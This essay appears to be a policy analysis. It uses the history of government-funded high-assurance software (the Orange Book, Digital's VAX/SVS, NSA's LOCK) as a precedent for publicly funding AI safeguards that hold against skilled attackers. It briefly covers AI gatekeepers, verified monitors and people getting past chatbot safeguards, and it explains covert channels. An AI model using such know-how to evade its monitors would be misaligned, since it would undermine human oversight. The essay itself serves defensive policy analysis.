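# Government-funded high-assurance software as a precedent for AI safeguards that withstand skilled attackers

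## What high assurance means, and why buyers rarely pay for it

High-assurance software comes with reliable evidence that skilled, well-funded attackers cannot make it break its security rules. The evidence usually comes from a mathematical proof, a determined attack by hired experts, or both. Little software has such evidence. Since the early 1970s, governments, especially the US government, have paid for much of the software that does, while ordinary companies and households have mostly bought software with weak evidence of security or none.

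Some people who work on AI safety take this history as a precedent. AI companies already build safeguards, meaning measures that stop people from misusing an AI system or stop the system from acting outside its permission. Models trained to refuse certain requests are one example; filters on inputs and outputs are another, and so are sandboxes that limit what a system can reach. Customers will pay for product-grade safeguards, which cope with everyday misuse. On this view they will not pay for adversarial-grade ones, which have to hold against a capable attacker who studies the system and keeps trying, so public or philanthropic money should. The argument needs four premises:

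1. Left to themselves, buyers pay for product-grade security and little more.
2. States paid for most of the tier above it.
3. The systems that engineers built with that money held up against experts.
4. AI safeguards resemble those systems closely enough for the same approach to work.

Even if the economic argument is right, the conclusion could be wrong if nobody knows how to build an AI safeguard that withstands skilled attackers, however much money is available. If the engineering does carry over, another remedy, such as making vendors pay for the damage, could still work better than public funding.

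### What it takes to trust a login program

Assurance is the evidence that a system meets its security claims. A buyer needs it to tell apart products with the same security features, because a feature list doesn't reveal bugs. For example, two vendors could sell login programs that scramble stored passwords and lock an account for ten minutes after five wrong tries, but one of the programs could have a bug that lets in anybody who types a password longer than 256 characters.

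To produce that evidence, someone must first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Here it might require the program to open a session for an account only if the password typed matches the one on file, and to refuse the account for ten minutes after five wrong tries in a row. Testers can then check the program against the specification, but only on a sample of inputs. A keyboard with 95 characters allows about 6.6 quadrillion eight-character passwords, and a machine trying a million a second would need some 210 years to get through them. It would still miss the bug, which appears only at 257 characters. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification, covers every possible input. However, the proof doesn't cover requirements missing from the specification. If nobody wrote down that the program must not copy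 passwords into a log file, a proved program might still do so.

The proof also assumes that the hardware and software beneath the login program work correctly. The operating system can read the program's memory, and a faulty processor can turn a "no" into a "yes". The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claims to hold, and engineers try to keep it small. One way is to build on a microkernel, an operating-system core stripped to the minimum. Heiser's *seL4* puts a typical conventional kernel at about a thousand times the size. A good microkernel provides separation, which means that code in one partition of the computer cannot read or disturb another except through permitted channels, so a broken printer driver cannot get at the passwords.

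Assurance also depends on the threat model, which describes what an attacker knows, can reach and can do. Evidence that holds under one threat model can be worthless under another. For example, a laboratory testing high-security locks in 2000 might have required them to resist picking for ten minutes but ignored bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key so that the pins jump. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) reports that better tools had made bumping a major threat by 2010. American laboratories seem reluctant to withdraw old certificates, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

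A red team, a group of experts who attack a system to measure its defences, can test the assumptions on which a proof depends. Anderson's rule of thumb in the same chapter is that assurance for a new product depends on whether capable, motivated people have attacked it enough, and he then asks how to define "enough". Most buyers cannot run such an attack, so they rely on evaluation, in which an outside body examines a product against published criteria and issues a rating. The two most relevant schemes are the Orange Book, a US government scale from the 1980s, and its international successor, the Common Criteria, which has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels.

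### How the comparison reached AI safety

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, interviewed several veterans of high-assurance computing. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, he asked whether anyone had ever started work on a security problem a decade or two before it became urgent. Schell, a retired Air Force colonel and a principal author of the Orange Book, said yes. The Ware Report of 1970 had set out the problem of keeping secrets on shared computers, and the Anderson Panel of 1972 had planned a long programme of building and evaluating secure kernels. Schell did not expect to find many more examples, and he thought that even the ones he knew had mostly failed to deliver when the need arrived. He attributed the slow progress mainly to a persistent decision not to spend serious money.

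Kathleen Fisher ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that built vehicles with formally verified software. Muehlhauser asked her the old question of how anyone could prove things about a system that keeps changing as it learns. She answered that engineers can use a simplex architecture, in which a sophisticated controller flies the aircraft while a small monitor checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to leave those limits, a switch passes control to a simple backup. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the sophisticated controller.

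The precedent relies partly on the work of Gerwin Klein, who led the proof of the seL4 microkernel at an Australian public research centre. Klein described the same design to Muehlhauser, but said that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, nobody can verify that it is safe, because nobody knows what it will do. That is a problem for the fourth premise.

None of the three said outright that public money should buy AI safeguards. That step came later, when the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a programme that originally aimed to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against mathematical guarantees. David Dalrymple, who led the programme, likened it to HACMS when he spoke to TNW (2024). The programme's revised plan of May 2026 keeps the comparison but uses it for a different purpose. Ammann's *Safeguarded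 AI* cites HACMS and seL4 as evidence that verified software can withstand sustained expert attack, and proposes using AI to produce far more of it, starting with cybersecurity. She says the programme changed because AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers came to look less likely. ARIA now invokes HACMS mainly as a precedent for securing software and machines, as HACMS did, but with AI writing the proofs. Fisher now runs ARIA, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher*.

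Others draw less encouraging lessons from the same history. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) recalls that the US government and commercial vendors both invested heavily in the scheme and then largely abandoned it. He presents this as a warning to anyone who wants to mandate better security. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker, writing with AI safety in mind, calls sixty years of security standards and testing "at best a partial success".

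### Why buyers underpay

Fisher told Muehlhauser that security attracts little investment because it only ensures that a thing works the way it should, whereas a new capability can raise productivity or profits. This makes security, in Fisher's words, "a cost center rather than a profit center". That explains why vendors are reluctant to invest, but not why customers who suffer from break-ins don't offer to pay more.

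The usual explanation is George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market, which Anderson applied to security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons reach the market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Good cars are no longer for sale, even though many people would have paid $3,000 for one. Software buyers are in the same position because secure and insecure products look alike to them.

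Software vendors often don't know how secure their own products are, as Anderson and Moore point out in *The Economics of Information Security*, whereas the owner of a defective car knows that it is defective. A vendor who wanted to prove its software's quality would first have to pay to assess it.

Part of the loss also falls on people who neither bought nor sold the software. Anderson repeats an observation by the economist Hal Varian about attacks in which criminals flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked home computers. A user might gladly spend $100 on software that protects his own machine, but is unlikely to spend even $1 to stop that machine from attacking Amazon. Much AI misuse also harms outsiders. When someone gets past a chatbot's safeguards and uses it to plan a fraud, the victim is usually not a customer of the company that built it.

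Assurance is also nearly all fixed cost. The first copy of a program may cost millions and the next one almost nothing, and the proof or expert attack is part of the cost of the first copy. The vendor has to spend that money early. Anderson argues that in these markets the firm that ships first often wins everything, so it is rational to ship now and fix the product by version 3. The US National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a committee's account of the market in 1990, found that a vendor who released a more secure product before its competitors could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same from everyone. Vendors told the committee that customers described the security they would like but never said they would refuse to buy without it.

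Some of this low demand was sensible. The National Academies listed five incidents typical of a corporate security officer's work, among them an employee who cut certain customers' bills in return for a fee. All five culprits stayed within their legitimate access on the computer, so a formally verified kernel would not have stopped them, and the officers wanted better logs instead. A company whose main worry is its own staff faces different threats from an intelligence service, so it can reasonably decline to pay for the same defences.

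### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A vendor could bring its product up to high assurance for a fixed cost of $40 million. Each ordinary buyer would pay $50 extra for a product that he knew to be secure. A defence ministry, which faces skilled attackers and employs people who can check the evidence, would pay up to $60 million. Write *N* for the number of ordinary buyers, *w* for the extra each would pay, *b* for the share of them who believe the vendor's claim, *S* for the state's payment and *F* for the fixed cost. The vendor gains by investing when

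*N* × *w* × *b* + *S* > *F*.

| Ordinary buyers | Share who believe the claim | Extra revenue from them | State payment needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | all | $10 million | $30 million |
| 200,000 | one in ten | $1 million | $39 million |
| 1,000,000 | all | $50 million | none |
| 1,000,000 | one in ten | $5 million | $35 million |

Without the ministry, only a large market of convinced buyers can justify the investment, and even that may not be enough. If the $50 premium is spread over five years at $10 a year but disappears after two, the vendor collects $20 million from its million buyers and loses money.

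The inequality leaves out damage to outsiders because nobody pays the vendor to prevent it. If each secure copy spared outsiders $300 in losses, 200,000 copies would save them $60 million. That is more than the cost of the work, yet without the ministry the vendor would still not do it. This is the best economic case for public funding, since a government could reasonably pay to prevent those losses even if it had no use for the product.

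A grant isn't necessarily the right tool, because a government can change the other terms as well. Liability, for example, raises *w*. When a customer in the United States disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, whereas in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Anderson reports that American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

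Governments can also shrink *N*. Around 1990, American vendors needed case-by-case approval to export any system that reached the top two Orange Book classes. The National Academies found that officials had granted every such application over the previous three years, about 15 a year, but that the requirement still discouraged vendors from building systems for those classes. Schell told Muehlhauser that promises of government-endorsed secure products had also discouraged private investment. He had helped found a company that sold such a product, so he is not neutral, but the export rule alone made the government partly responsible for the weak private market of those years.

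A vendor cannot count on *S* either. The National Academies found that even agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever available product met their needs.

The remaining term is *F*, which Ammann hopes AI will reduce by taking over the work of proof. If the cost in the example fell from $40 million to $8 million, 200,000 convinced buyers would cover it without the ministry's money. If only one buyer in ten believed the vendor, sales would still bring in only $1 million.

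## The Orange Book: a scale meant to create a market

Buyers who cannot judge a vendor's security claim may still believe a government body that has checked it. In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for its cover's colour, and offered to rate commercial products against it free of charge. The officials behind the scheme expected vendors to compete for high ratings and customers to pay for products that earned them. They turned to the market after the government had spent the 1970s commissioning secure systems and got few usable ones.

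### Secrets on a shared computer

A defence agency could protect an early computer by locking it in a vault and running one job at a time. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, ended this approach. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command had a typical problem. Most of its cargo and passenger flights were unclassified, but it occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted to store the details on the same mainframe that people without a security clearance used every day.

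A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation reported in 1970 that nobody could build such a system securely with the technology of the time, and that average commercial software was unlikely to have the necessary controls. Lipner, who worked on the airlift command's request, writes that the Ware Report in effect told the command it could not have what it needed. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes Roger Schell, then a major in the Air Force division that handled new computer systems, as complaining that Ware's group offered "almost nothing by way of solutions".

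Schell commissioned another study in 1972, from a panel led by the consultant James P. Anderson (not the Ross Anderson who wrote on security economics). The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely put users with different clearances on one machine, and it proposed an $8 million research programme. Expert attackers, then called tiger teams, had succeeded every time they tried to break an existing system. Schaefer had worked alongside such a team and later became chief scientist of the centre that ran the Orange Book. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he recalls that patched systems were easier to break into the next time, because the patches generally introduced new flaws.

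The panel's alternative to patching was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. It had to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

If a program can rewrite the list of permissions, the check is worthless. If the printing software can read files without a check, it has to be as trustworthy as the monitor itself. Engineers also need to be able to examine the whole mechanism to know that it meets the other two requirements. Schell called the software that implements the monitor a security kernel. The Orange Book later changed "small" to "sufficiently simple", because a short program can still be hard to understand.

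The panel also needed rules for the monitor to enforce. Most computers let the owner of a file decide who may read it, which security engineers call discretionary control. This fails against a Trojan horse, a useful-looking program with a hidden purpose. Suppose an analyst runs a calendar program that quietly copies his secret file into a file that everyone can read. The computer allows the copy because the program runs with the analyst's own permissions. Under mandatory control, the system labels every user and file, and the analyst cannot change the labels. Nobody can read a file above his clearance, and no program with access to secrets can write to a file with a lower label, so the copy fails. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned these rules into the mathematical model that dominated the field for the next decade.

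### From building systems to rating them

Honeywell sold Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had aimed for security from the start. Schell wanted to rebuild it around a security kernel, and he arranged money from the Air Force, Honeywell and DARPA for the effort, called Project Guardian. Honeywell would also build a small secure computer, the Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), to handle traffic between the mainframe and its terminals.

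Some senior Air Force executives objected that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Headquarters never fully funded the project, and by 1976 the arrangements had collapsed while the new Multics was still in early design. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors may also have doubted whether one service should pay to solve a problem the whole department shared. If so, the Air Force was rather like the home user Varian describes, who will pay to protect himself but won't pay to protect Amazon.

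DARPA kept the research going, and by the late 1970s it was paying all or part of the cost of at least four secure operating systems, including SCOMP. Government contractors built all of them. Even Honeywell did the work in its contracting organisation rather than in the part of the company that developed commercial products, so these projects had no obvious route to a machine that an ordinary customer could buy.

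Stephen Walker, who had managed DARPA's security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and led a change of strategy. The Defense Department would publish security criteria for vendors to meet in the products they already sold, instead of commissioning secure systems. Lipner could not establish exactly why Walker changed course, but there were practical reasons. Schaefer writes that the department's special-purpose computers were becoming harder and more expensive to maintain as manufacturers discontinued the hardware and the people who understood the systems moved on. Vendors also disliked the new plan less than building to government specifications.

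Walker first suggested an autonomous office inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, but the proposal failed. He then proposed putting an evaluation centre in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. When he told Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president, then said he was willing to support the earlier idea. The Defense Department set up the centre inside the NSA in 1981, with Schell as deputy director.

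### The classes

Schell designed the scale for procurement officers, who knew how to write a purchase specification but could not be expected to compare competing security designs. A rival proposal would have let vendors choose their requirements from a menu to suit each application. Schell persuaded his colleagues that buyers needed a short series of levels, each including all the requirements of the levels below it.

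The table below lists the seven classes, with the examples that Schaefer and Lipner report from the 1982 drafting stage and Lipner's count of completed evaluations.

| Class | What it adds | Example in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product met no higher class | – | – |
| C1 | Users log in and can keep others out of their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | A log that ties security-related actions to individual users | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
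| B1 | Labels and mandatory control for a defined set of users and files | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory control of everything; a formal model of the rules; work on covert channels | Multics as modified for the Air Force | 6 |
| B3 | A full reference monitor, with unnecessary code kept out of it | The Multics planned in Project Guardian | 5 |
| A1 | No new functions; a formally specified design and a proof that it follows the rules | SCOMP and three other government-funded systems | 4 |

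The centre's staff thought the interesting work started at B2, where a vendor had to deal with covert channels, which leak information through something not meant for communication. For example, a hostile program with access to secrets could fill the disk to signal a one and free some space to signal a zero. A program without clearance could then read the message one digit at a time by checking whether it could save a small file. Designers could rarely remove all such channels without slowing the machine badly, so they tried to make the channels too slow to be useful.

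Class A1 required the vendor to prove that the design followed the security rules, but not that the code followed the design. Boyer and Moore, two specialists in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who had led work on a provably secure operating system, defended it, arguing that a proof about code was irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so checking designs brought benefits sooner. The 1982 draft also included a class A2, which required proof of the code, but the published Orange Book omitted it because nobody could yet meet it.

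They expected vendors to enter at C2, which required little change to many existing products, and then move up to higher classes. B1 was supposed to give vendors and customers some practice with mandatory control, and the centre's staff called it the version with "training wheels". All the examples at B2 and above had drawn on government money for research, development or modifications. The government was now asking vendors to finance the same kind of work themselves, in the hope of sales.

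### How far vendors climbed

Lipner's table lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Only 15 were at B2 or above, including four at A1. Even these figures are high, because they count successive versions of one product separately and include a few databases and network components. Only three evaluations had reached B2 or higher by the end of 1990, and several of the later evaluations at these levels were for new versions of SCOMP.

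SCOMP earned its A1 rating in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would open up at most 5% more of the market than B3, so the company aimed for B3 and did no further formal verification. Other vendors also gave up on the upper classes. IBM developed a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix, but handed it to a consultancy that Walker had founded, and Digital cancelled a kernel intended for A1 in 1990. In 2014, an updated SCOMP was the only high-assurance product from the Orange Book years that Lipner could still find on sale.

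The evaluations were partly to blame. The Orange Book's drafters thought its criteria were precise, but they often disagreed when evaluators asked them what a phrase meant. C2, for instance, required control over access to "named objects". In an online forum, evaluators and vendors argued over, among other things, whether these included the channels through which running programs exchange messages, and whether the login rules applied to operators in the machine room who could pick up the tapes. In 1988 an evaluator there defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The forum accumulated more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

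A ruling could take weeks, months or years. According to Schaefer, the centre treated each one as a precedent, and the precedents always seemed to add requirements. Vendors often had to commit to a design before they knew what the evaluators would accept, and changing it later was extremely costly. Some projects took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor gave up. The centre's managers froze the text of the criteria while they sought agreement across the Defense Department to make it a formal standard. Schaefer says he had to defend criteria that he and his colleagues knew were flawed.

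Evaluation increased a product's fixed cost and delayed the sales meant to cover it. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which highly rated products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market, so buyers chose newer, less secure ones. With fewer sales, each copy had to cover a larger share of the development cost.

The centre responded by aiming lower. A 1987 federal policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors had completed 20 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1990 and completed another 56 by 1998, half of them in 1994 and 1995. Lipner thinks the policy worked, more or less by default. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, so an agency could hardly buy an unevaluated one.

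This is evidence that government demand could get vendors to seek ratings. But C2 was close to what they already sold, and commercial customers could use its features. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have introduced those features anyway. A similar policy for B2 would have forced many vendors to redesign their operating systems, so the C2 policy's success doesn't show that a B2 policy would have worked as well.

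### Why demand failed

Lipner says the scale failed at the top because the government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, and because neither companies nor agencies valued the specific changes the Orange Book required. He has a personal stake in this account, since he was the manager who cancelled Digital's kernel for lack of customers.

There is good evidence that people disliked mandatory control. The Naval Research Laboratory built an experimental military message system on the Bell–LaPadula rules and, according to Lipner, found it almost unusable. An officer reading secret messages may want to send a colleague an unclassified note about lunch. The computer cannot determine whether the note contains a secret, so under the strict rules it has to block the officer from sending it at the lower level. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs from the rules,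 but the exemptions undermined the security argument that had justified the rules.

The Pentagon had met a similar problem in the late 1960s with ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that gave each new file the highest label of anything its author had opened during the session and restricted it to people who were allowed to see all of those files. Schaefer, who helped to formalise the policy, recalls that new files were often closed to everyone except their authors, and that users sometimes could not reopen files they had just made. The rules did suit some simpler jobs. Air Force programmers with Secret clearance wrote models for analysts to run on Top Secret data, and Lipner has heard informally that mandatory control was useful there.

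Commercial buyers had less reason to want it. Banks worried more about someone altering a record than reading it, and companies had no clearances for the labels to match. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticised the Orange Book for its heavy emphasis on preventing disclosure, its weak treatment of data integrity and its scant coverage of networks. It also reported a perception in the market that the criteria reflected only military needs. Lipner calls mandatory control and the formal models behind it a blind alley, while Bell (2005), in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, maintains that the work identified security principles that still hold. Both could be right, because people may not want to use a product built on sound principles.

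The rival explanation is that the government undercut its own demand by not buying what it had asked for. C. Bonneau, who gave MacKenzie and Pottinger the SCOMP sales figures, told them that agencies would issue requests for proposals with strong security requirements, which "would be waived, watered down". This fits the National Academies' finding that agencies tended to buy whatever was available.

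Schaefer reports that after Multics received its B2 rating, the Air Force tried to specify a B2 or equivalent operating system in a purchase. The procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because no other product could comply in time. Honeywell had done what the scheme was meant to encourage, but it could not collect the reward because it had done so before anyone else. A government that wants to draw companies into a new market has to be willing to buy from the first one, even before it has competitors.

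Other buyers asked for more assurance than they needed. Schaefer says that many contracts specified A1 for systems where B1 would have been enough, because nearly every user was cleared for nearly all the data. One contract demanded A2, a class that existed only in the drafts, so that its system would not become obsolete. Meanwhile, more than one agency wanted the criteria to be optional because there was "no validated computer security threat". Vendors could not learn much about real demand from these customers.

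Some of this evidence favours Lipner's explanation. Schaefer and his colleagues could not persuade the centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the list of rated systems, even though the centre already owned a B2 system, a Multics machine called Dockmaster that it had bought for its evaluators. These officials understood the threat better than almost anyone, and no procurement officer was stopping them from using the machine. Schaefer attributes their refusal to awkward software. The Air Force's attempt to buy a B2 system is evidence against Lipner's explanation, because the customer wanted the product and the government's own rules blocked the requirement.

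Honeywell's 5% estimate suggests a third problem, which is that hardly anyone would choose a product for its additional proof. A1 and B3 systems have the same functions and differ mainly in the evidence that the design is right. Dislike of mandatory controls cannot explain why A1 was worth so little extra, because B3 customers had to accept the same controls. The estimate is a forecast by one company's marketing staff, made when agencies were already waiving requirements, so it may understate what a more reliable government buyer would have paid. Still, it is the closest thing in this history to a price for assurance alone.

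Lipner's explanation seems sufficient for the commercial market. Companies had little use for military labels, and better behaviour by federal buyers would not have changed that. For the government market, both explanations are partly true, but the evidence is mostly recollections by people who had written the criteria or tried to sell products that met them. A count of the purchases that began with a B2 requirement and then dropped it would help show how much demand the government eliminated. It still wouldn't show how many vendors would have sought higher ratings if all agencies had enforced B2, because the only general requirement in those years was for C2.

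## Two systems built to the top class: one paid for by a vendor, one by the NSA

Digital Equipment, then a large American computer maker, built a kernel for class A1, the top of the Orange Book scale, which required a proof that the design followed the security rules. The NSA paid Honeywell for another A1 project, LOCK. Both teams worked to the same criteria at about the same time, so their projects allow a rough comparison of private and public funding at that level. Neither system received the rating. Digital cancelled its kernel in 1990, and LOCK's builders never finished the evaluation. But military sites around the world later used a mail filter built on LOCK.

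### Digital's virtual machines

Digital's VAX computers ran an operating system called VMS, and customers had written their software for it. Around 1980 Digital considered the usual design for a secure system, a small kernel with a VMS emulator on top to run existing programs. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, explains why the company rejected this design. The emulator would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to revise it every time VMS changed. That was too expensive for what the paper calls the "limited market" for A1 systems. The emulator would also have run more slowly than VMS and probably faced export controls, so Digital could not have replaced VMS with it. Customers increasingly wanted Unix too, which would have required a second emulator.

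Digital instead built a virtual machine monitor, a program that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, each running its own operating system. The monitor only had to imitate the processor, which was simpler than an operating system and changed less often. An agency could run VMS for secret work and ULTRIX, Digital's version of Unix, for unclassified work on the same VAX. The monitor labeled each virtual machine and virtual disk and applied mandatory control to those instead of to individual programs and files. An intruder could take over VMS completely in one virtual machine without reaching the monitor. At worst, the intruder could harm other virtual machines that shared its disks. The monitor's security did not depend on VMS, so Digital did not have to prove anything about VMS.

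This works only if the processor hands control to the monitor whenever a program in a virtual machine tries to read or change something privileged. The VAX did not always do so. One instruction, for example, let any program read the processor's real status. Digital's engineers changed the microcode, the low-level program inside the processor, so that such instructions either pass control to the monitor or report the simulated status.

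Privilege levels were harder to imitate. The VAX had four, VMS used all of them, and the kernel needed the most privileged one to itself. The engineers ran the top two levels of each virtual machine at the real second level and hid this from VMS. This removed the barrier between those two levels, but it gave attackers no new access because VMS already let any program at the second level promote itself to the first.

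The VAX/SVS developers kept the kernel simple where they could, leaving out some usual features of virtual machine monitors, such as the ability to run a copy of the monitor inside one of its own virtual machines. They also organised the kernel in layers. In *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) count layering and minimisation among the project's most useful lessons.

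By 1990 the team was developing the kernel on a machine that ran the kernel itself. On a typical day about 40 engineers and managers shared a single VAX 8800, editing, compiling and formatting documents in virtual machines. Karger and colleagues call the response time adequate, but they were judging their own work and do not compare the system's speed with that of ordinary VMS. Still, a team with strict deadlines relied on the system every day, so it was at least usable for software development.

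Digital cancelled the kernel while it was still under evaluation and the formal proofs were in progress. Lipner, who made the decision, says the market was too small. The engineers had seen this problem a decade earlier and had chosen a design that would be cheap to maintain, but that design did not enlarge the market or avoid the export rules, which applied to any A1 system. It is unclear how many sales Digital expected to lose to those rules, so they may have been a minor reason for the cancellation or an important one.

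Richard Smith, an engineer who worked on LOCK, writes in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (2001) that Digital's kernel ended up in one commercial product, the VAX 8800. That is hard to reconcile with Karger and colleagues, who name the 8800 as existing hardware on which the kernel ran and say that Digital had made no commitment to sell the kernel. Smith's informant was Tim Leonard of Digital, and a Leonard had co-written a paper on the changes to the processor. Perhaps Tim Leonard meant that the new microcode shipped.

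### LOCK and its table of permissions

The NSA centre that issued Orange Book ratings also commissioned LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, to meet or exceed A1. Honeywell won the contract in 1987. When it left the computer business in 1989, it spun off the team as Secure Computing. LOCK cost about $23 million up to 1992.

LOCK made its security decisions on a separate computer, connected to the main one by fast shared memory. Whenever a program tried to open a file, the main computer checked with the second one, so a hostile program on the main machine had less chance of corrupting the rules. The NSA wanted at least 80% of the speed of a comparable Unix machine, and LOCK reached about 97%, although it had a second computer to help and the Unix machine had only one processor. Fewer than 1,000 lines of code ran with full hardware privileges, but the whole trusted computing base was about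 116,000 lines, which is a lot to analyse completely.

The most durable idea in LOCK was type enforcement. The system assigns every running program to a domain and every piece of data to a type, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. On a computer that filters all mail between two networks, for example, the table would let the receiving program write only "unchecked" messages, the filter read unchecked messages and write "checked" ones, and the sending program read only checked ones. An attacker who hijacks the receiving program still cannot pass a message directly to the sending program, because the two programs share no type. Even a privileged user cannot switch the table off. Every message therefore has to go through the filter, though a badly written filter can still approve the wrong one.

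The NSA's contract required a proof about the older rules, which keep secret data from uncleared users. LOCK's mathematicians expressed these rules as noninterference, which means that nothing a program does at a higher level may change what a program at a lower level can observe. This also covers covert channels. The mathematicians wrote the rules and the design in a specification language called Gypsy, then used Gypsy's software to check that the design obeyed the rules.

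The software of the late 1980s could barely manage this. An attempt to specify the system down to the level of the code became too complex for the software to handle. About 61% of the Gypsy text consisted of lemmas, intermediate results that the automatic prover needed but that people could understand the specification without. Checking took so long that one mathematician ran three proofs at once on three machines. Some of the team doubted that Gypsy's reasoning was sound, and the proofs were too laborious to recheck by hand. The team had more success with proofs written for other mathematicians to read. These gave a better idea of why the system was secure, but they relied on readers to notice mistakes.

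### What formal assurance cost and found

Federal contract rules required Secure Computing to record its labour on more than 300 tasks, so Smith could calculate how many hours the formal work took. Writing the formal specifications, proving them consistent, and matching them to part of the code took 37,581 of the 211,391 hours spent on software, or 18%. This formal work added 58% to the labour of writing the trusted code. All the high-assurance work, including the documents the government required for LOCK's encryption unit, added 26% to the software project.

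The 58% is probably too high, because the comparison leaves out the trusted code's share of system design and testing. But it also leaves out work that would have raised the figure. Secure Computing never went through the A1 evaluation, and the team finished matching the specification to the code only for the data structures and two of the kernel's services.

Whichever figure is used, most of the labour went into work other than proof. Even if all the formal work had been free, the other 82% of the software hours would have remained. Ammann's plan relies on cheaper proof, which would have reduced LOCK's fixed cost but come nowhere near eliminating it.

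Smith also counted how many flaws each activity uncovered in LOCK's multilevel security, the mechanism that keeps data at different classification levels apart. The last column shows each activity's share of the total labour spent on these five activities.

| Activity | Share of multilevel flaws found | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the ordinary system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing the formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
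| Proving that the design obeys the rules | 25% | 8% |
| Matching the specifications to the code | 18% | 12% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities found 68% of the flaws in 47% of the hours. The proofs found especially many flaws per hour, but they required formal specifications, which took three times as long to write.

The LOCK results understate the value of testing because the project began as research, and formal work took priority over testing when the two competed for resources. When engineers later tested every combination of security levels in the mail filter, they found numerous flaws in the same mechanism on their first runs. Smith admits that nobody knows how many of the flaws found by formal methods would have turned up in a thorough test programme.

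Schell rejected the figures. In *TCSEC*, a set of annotated conference slides, Smith (2013) recalls Schell telling him that they were completely different from those he had seen on other A1 projects, so LOCK must have carried out the A1 process incorrectly. Schell had no documents to support this, and Smith disagreed. Government consultants had reviewed LOCK's specifications and proofs, which supports Smith's position, though one project can hardly establish what A1 normally cost.

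Schell also said at the conference that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. He and some NSA veterans mentioned a Multics machine that had supposedly run for twenty years without one. Smith notes that they offered no evidence it had stayed secure.

LOCK doesn't settle that argument, because its figures count the flaws its builders found rather than those left for an attacker, and no outside team ever tested LOCK itself. The figures are good evidence that formal methods find design errors in whatever the specification covers. But the third premise of the precedent also requires evidence that experts attacked the finished system and failed.

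### A mail filter nobody had planned

By 1991 LOCK was, in Smith's words, "a solution looking for a problem". It was a multi-user computer for people at text terminals, and offices had replaced such machines with networked PCs. The PCs had no multilevel security, so military organisations built a separate network for each security level and often carried data between the networks on disks.

Secure Computing used its own research money to add Internet networking to LOCK, and by mid-1992 LOCK could receive an email on a network at one classification level and deliver it on a network at another. It took another $9 million and about two years to turn this into the Standard Mail Guard, which connected Secret networks to unclassified ones. The guard sent a message out of the Secret network only after a user there had reviewed it by hand and confirmed that it contained nothing classified.

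About half the development effort went into making LOCK faster and more reliable. Smith judges the original too unreliable for serious use despite its proofs, but the guard could run under load for weeks without crashing. Before the first installation in 1994, the team tested every domain in the type enforcement table against every other domain and type, and attacked the network software through all its known weaknesses. A separate acceptance test took more than 500 hours. Independent testers also examined the guard before sites received permission to use it.

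The proof contributed less to this success than one might expect. A mail guard moves messages from a secret network to an unclassified one, which multilevel security forbids, so the guard's software had to bypass the mechanism that the mathematicians had verified. The first release came with a proof that LOCK enforced its rules correctly except when privileged software bypassed them, so customers could not use it to judge whether the guard would leak. In later releases, the team rewrote the specification to describe what the guard was supposed to do, which made the proofs relevant again.

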